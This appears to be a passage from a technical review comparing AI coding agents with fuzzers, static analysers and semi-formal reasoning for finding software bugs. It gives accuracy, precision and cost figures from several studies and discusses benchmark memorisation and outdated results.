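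- **macOS.** A helper program for the Finder let any local user take over system files and gain full control of the computer. Apple has fixed it.
- **Caliptra, an open hardware security module.** An attacker could swap the firmware between the moment the module checked it and the moment it loaded it. The developers have fixed this too.
- **The Rust compiler.** Claude found dozens of cases where the compiler accepts code that breaks the language's safety rules. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, one is a five-line program that reads freed memory.
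- **The Linux eBPF verifier.** Informal proofs exposed more than a hundred errors.

The last case was an error in the eBPF verifier, itself a static analyser, which Linux uses to decide whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One of its rules relied on a certain pointer never being null, but applied this to a comparison of only the lowest 32 bits, which can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address is not. The verifier therefore let through a dangerous memory read. The error had been there since 2020, and a local user could exploit it to gain extra privileges.

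Anthropic concluded that the simplest methods worked best, and advises defenders to start with them. The results support this for logic bugs, but provide much less evidence about memory faults, where crashes give a fuzzer or symbolic executor a clear target.

### Structured reasoning without a formal tool

In an informal proof, a model must justify each step, as in a formal proof, but no tool checks the result. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) measured the effect of a similar method they call semi-formal reasoning, in which the agent must fill in a form before it answers. For example, to decide whether two patches have the same effect on a project's tests, it must state what each patch changes, trace each test through the code, and either give a test whose result differs between the patches or conclude that there is none. The agent can read the whole project but cannot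 run it.

One pair of patches came from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Both were meant to print a year's last two digits:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both patches appear to give "76". When the agent reasoned freely, it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the form, it had to trace the call, and it found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes when it passes a number.

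The table shows accuracy on all the tasks. A bug counts as located if the agent's first five guesses cover every place the developers' fix changed.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | With the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 170 difficult pairs of patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Comparing 200 patches with a reference | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Comparing 200 patches with a reference | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
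| Locating 90 bugs in Java projects | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| Locating 90 bugs in Java projects | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Answering 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Answering 15 questions about code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The form helped Opus on every task, but it helped Sonnet only with patches. On the difficult pairs, most of the gain came from recognising equivalent patches, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. Accuracy on patches that behaved differently, which is more relevant to finding bugs, rose only from 79% to 83%. The form does not guarantee a sound argument. In one case, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already dealt with the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer.

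These results suggest another explanation for some of the gains in earlier sections. A combined system usually breaks the task into steps, requires evidence and uses more computation than a direct question does, so the formal tool may account for only part of any improvement. Some of the gain from the form may also come from extra work, since the agent took 2.8 times as many steps with it on the difficult pairs.

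Separating these effects requires a third system with the same structure but no tool. The earlier test on Linux kernel alarms came close to this comparison. With the same model, BugLens reasoned in fixed steps and dismissed many real bugs, while Evident left the decision to an analyser and dismissed none. Codex cost more than twice as much as Evident and did no better than BugLens. Neither structure nor spending can explain Evident's better results on that task.

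### Published detectors on whole projects

The project-scale study by Li and colleagues tested KNighter on 110 known C and C++ bugs, and also covered other detectors and 155 Java faults. It is useful here because several of the detectors ran on GPT-5.4, the same model that Codex used. The table leaves out 50 Java resource leaks, which IRIS does not look for. The precision figures are lower bounds because the researchers counted every report about the affected files as false unless it matched the known fault.

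| Tool | C and C++: found, of 110 | Precision | Java: found, of 105 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 40% | 60 | 51% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 27% | 82 | 30% |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3% | – | – |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | – | – | 33 | 7% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 1% | 17 | 8% |
| Semgrep, a pattern-matching analyser | 0 | 0% | 7 | 0.3% |

IRIS still found almost twice as many Java faults as CodeQL, so the model clearly helps the analyser. But Codex, using the same model, found nearly twice as many as IRIS. Among the specialised detectors, INFERROI came closest to the agents. It uses a model to identify the statements that open and close a resource, and an ordinary algorithm to follow the paths between them. It found 33 of the 50 resource leaks, compared with 39 for Codex and 45 for Claude Code.

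A better model did not make up for the weaknesses of the older designs. IRIS found 43 of the 105 faults with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, although its precision improved. Li and colleagues conclude that the fixed workflow limits what a strong model can contribute.

The agents can miss relevant functions in large files, and formal tools could help. The agents search these files for familiar function names, and in one file of more than 17,000 lines neither agent noticed the kernel function `nlmsg_new`, which allocates memory. The faults they missed tended to be in larger files. IRIS and INFERROI did not show this pattern, because they use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a compact form. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory, Codex found 45 of the 50 known memory leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40.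 IRIS already uses CodeQL to list every library function that a project calls, and a similar list could help an agent find the relevant ones.

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 active projects and modules, most of them in versions newer than the models' training data. In C and C++, 9% of Codex's reports were false, compared with 74% for Claude Code and 86% for CodeQL. In Java, the figures were 32%, 82% and 77%. Codex labelled all the reports as real or false, including its own, so the labels could favour it. The researchers checked 621 labels by hand and agreed with 94%.

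An agent can also have a low false-alarm rate because it reports little. In OpenOLAT, an e-learning platform, Codex reported one path-traversal fault, which was real. SpotBugs, a conventional Java analyser, produced 677 warnings. Of the 300 that the researchers sampled, 232 were false and 68 counted as real. Several of those 68 may describe the same fault, but Codex probably stopped well before it had found everything.

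### Live use and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google runs a fuzzer and an agent side by side on new changes to V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, is designed for JavaScript engines. The agent, BigSleep, reviews each day's changes and writes a test for any bug it suspects. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted their reports from April to September 2026 in three ways:

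| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| Every report | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes twice across the counts because many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates that the bug tracker had not flagged. The last count is the most meaningful, and it is close to a tie.

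Groß found that 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapped between the fuzzer and the agent. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the potential overlap at about 60%. Even at 60%, a large share could be found by only one of the two tools, so Google gains from running both. This is good evidence that a strong agent has not made conventional bug-finding tools redundant, although a fuzzer is not a formal method. Groß could not compare the cost per bug because neither system had been tuned for it.

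The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, was a larger test. Teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper about the winning system, reports that spending in the final was limited to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on cloud computing. The systems had no internet access beyond approved models and services.

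These rules equalise spending and scoring, but they don't isolate the effect of any one tool. The finalists differed in their models, fuzzers, analysers and engineering, so a higher score could come from any of these. To explain performance better, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied source code and execution traces as well as the scores, and held discussions with every finalist team. Even with complete traces, some bugs are hard to credit to one tool. If a model writes an input, a fuzzer alters it and a sanitizer reports the crash, removing any of the three might cause the system to miss the bug.

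In their tests of CODE-AUGUR, Luo and colleagues later compared Atlantis, the 2025 competition winner, with Claude Code, a general agent. Using the same model, Claude Code found a larger share of the known faults at about a fifth of the cost. The test does not show Atlantis at its best, because Atlantis was built for a competition with far more money than the $100 per task it had here, but it does show that the winning 2025 design does not automatically outperform a 2026 agent.

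### Whether agents cost too much

Benjamin Livshits argues in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* that using agents alone on million-line repositories is "financially and computationally unsustainable", because the strongest models consume too many tokens. Livshits prefers designs like CODE-AUGUR, which leave the exhaustive work to a fuzzer.

The measured costs do not settle the matter in either direction:

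| Task | Combined system | General agent | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing an open-source project | CODE-AUGUR, $45 | Claude Code, $16 | Combined system |
| Checking one function for memory faults | AutoSOUP, $3 | Codex, $0.80 | Combined system |
| Judging one kernel alarm | Evident, $0.50 | Codex, over $1 | Combined system |
| Finding access-control faults | FLINT | Claude Code, four to five times as much | Agent |

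The agent was cheaper in the project audits, which come closest to Livshits's case. CODE-AUGUR cost about twice as much per fault as Claude Code with the same model, though its extra findings may be worth the money. The highest bill in the study by Li and colleagues was $1,247.66 for one project. It came from RepoAudit, a specialised detector that uses a language model to follow many paths one by one.

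Agents can be cheaper than Livshits expects. As a rough estimate, if a line of code takes ten tokens and a million tokens cost $3, reading a million lines once costs $30. The cost rises when an agent rereads the same code, but agents usually avoid this by searching for promising places and skipping the rest. This saves money but causes them to miss faults, as with the allocation function in the 17,000-line file. For large repositories, incomplete coverage is therefore a stronger reason than cost to add an analyser.

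Livshits also concedes that a separate fuzzing campaign for every assertion is expensive at scale, and that an agent can waste money repeatedly correcting a bad assertion. Model prices and abilities are also changing fast. In Luu, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, agents had to write a complete zstd program from the format's published standard. With GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, they spent $3.50 on average and passed every test 63% of the time, while with GPT-6 Astra they spent $1 and passed every test more than 99% of the time. Writing code is a different task from analysing it, but a change of this size within months could overturn any of the cost comparisons in the table.

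### Faults in the benchmarks

Known vulnerabilities are convenient test cases because somebody has already confirmed them, but they may be in a model's training data. Antipov reports that the newer Claude models had memorised some of the bugs in Anthropic's test. Using the same model on both sides of a comparison reduces this problem, as Ugare and Chandra argue, because both sides have memorised the same bugs. It solves the problem only partly, because a model that reviews code can act on a memorised bug directly, while a fuzzer still has to reach it. Memorisation may therefore have widened the gap between the methods in Anthropic's test. The new bugs found in macOS, Linux and Rust are better evidence that code review and informal proofs work, but there is no matching test of the other methods.

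Measured precision also depends on how a benchmark labels bug reports. In the old versions of the benchmark projects, Anthropic's models found 316 bugs besides the 21 in the test. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers. If a tool had reported all 337 bugs and nothing else, a benchmark that counted everything outside its list as false would give it a precision of 21/337, or 6%. Low precision on such benchmarks can therefore result from an incomplete list as well as from a poor tool. Counting unconfirmed reports as real overstates a tool's results, and would have credited Fuzzilli with 178 vulnerabilities instead of 37.

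Results also go out of date as models improve. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared three models with three conventional analysers on 63 vulnerabilities in ten C# projects. The models had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for the analysers. All three models, including GPT-4.1, are now far behind the best. *Less Is More*, in which agents came last, used models from 2024.

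Language models working alone improved quickly across versions in Anthropic's blind code-review test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this rise may come from memory, but a combined system that beat Sonnet 4.5 might lose to Mythos 5.2 alone. The formal tool can also add less when the combined system and the model-only baseline both use a better model. For example, proven facts from ESBMC helped the weakest model find invariants but gave the strongest almost no help.

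Better models may also make better use of the tools. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (August 2026), Luu gave agents 26 different instructions for the zstd task, including to use Lean, Verus or an SMT solver. Asking for a particular technique mostly made the results worse. GPT-6 Astra used the techniques more competently, but it got a perfect score with almost every instruction, so the task could no longer show whether the techniques helped. On a harder task, a mail protocol, some instructions gave somewhat better results than no instruction, at a higher cost.
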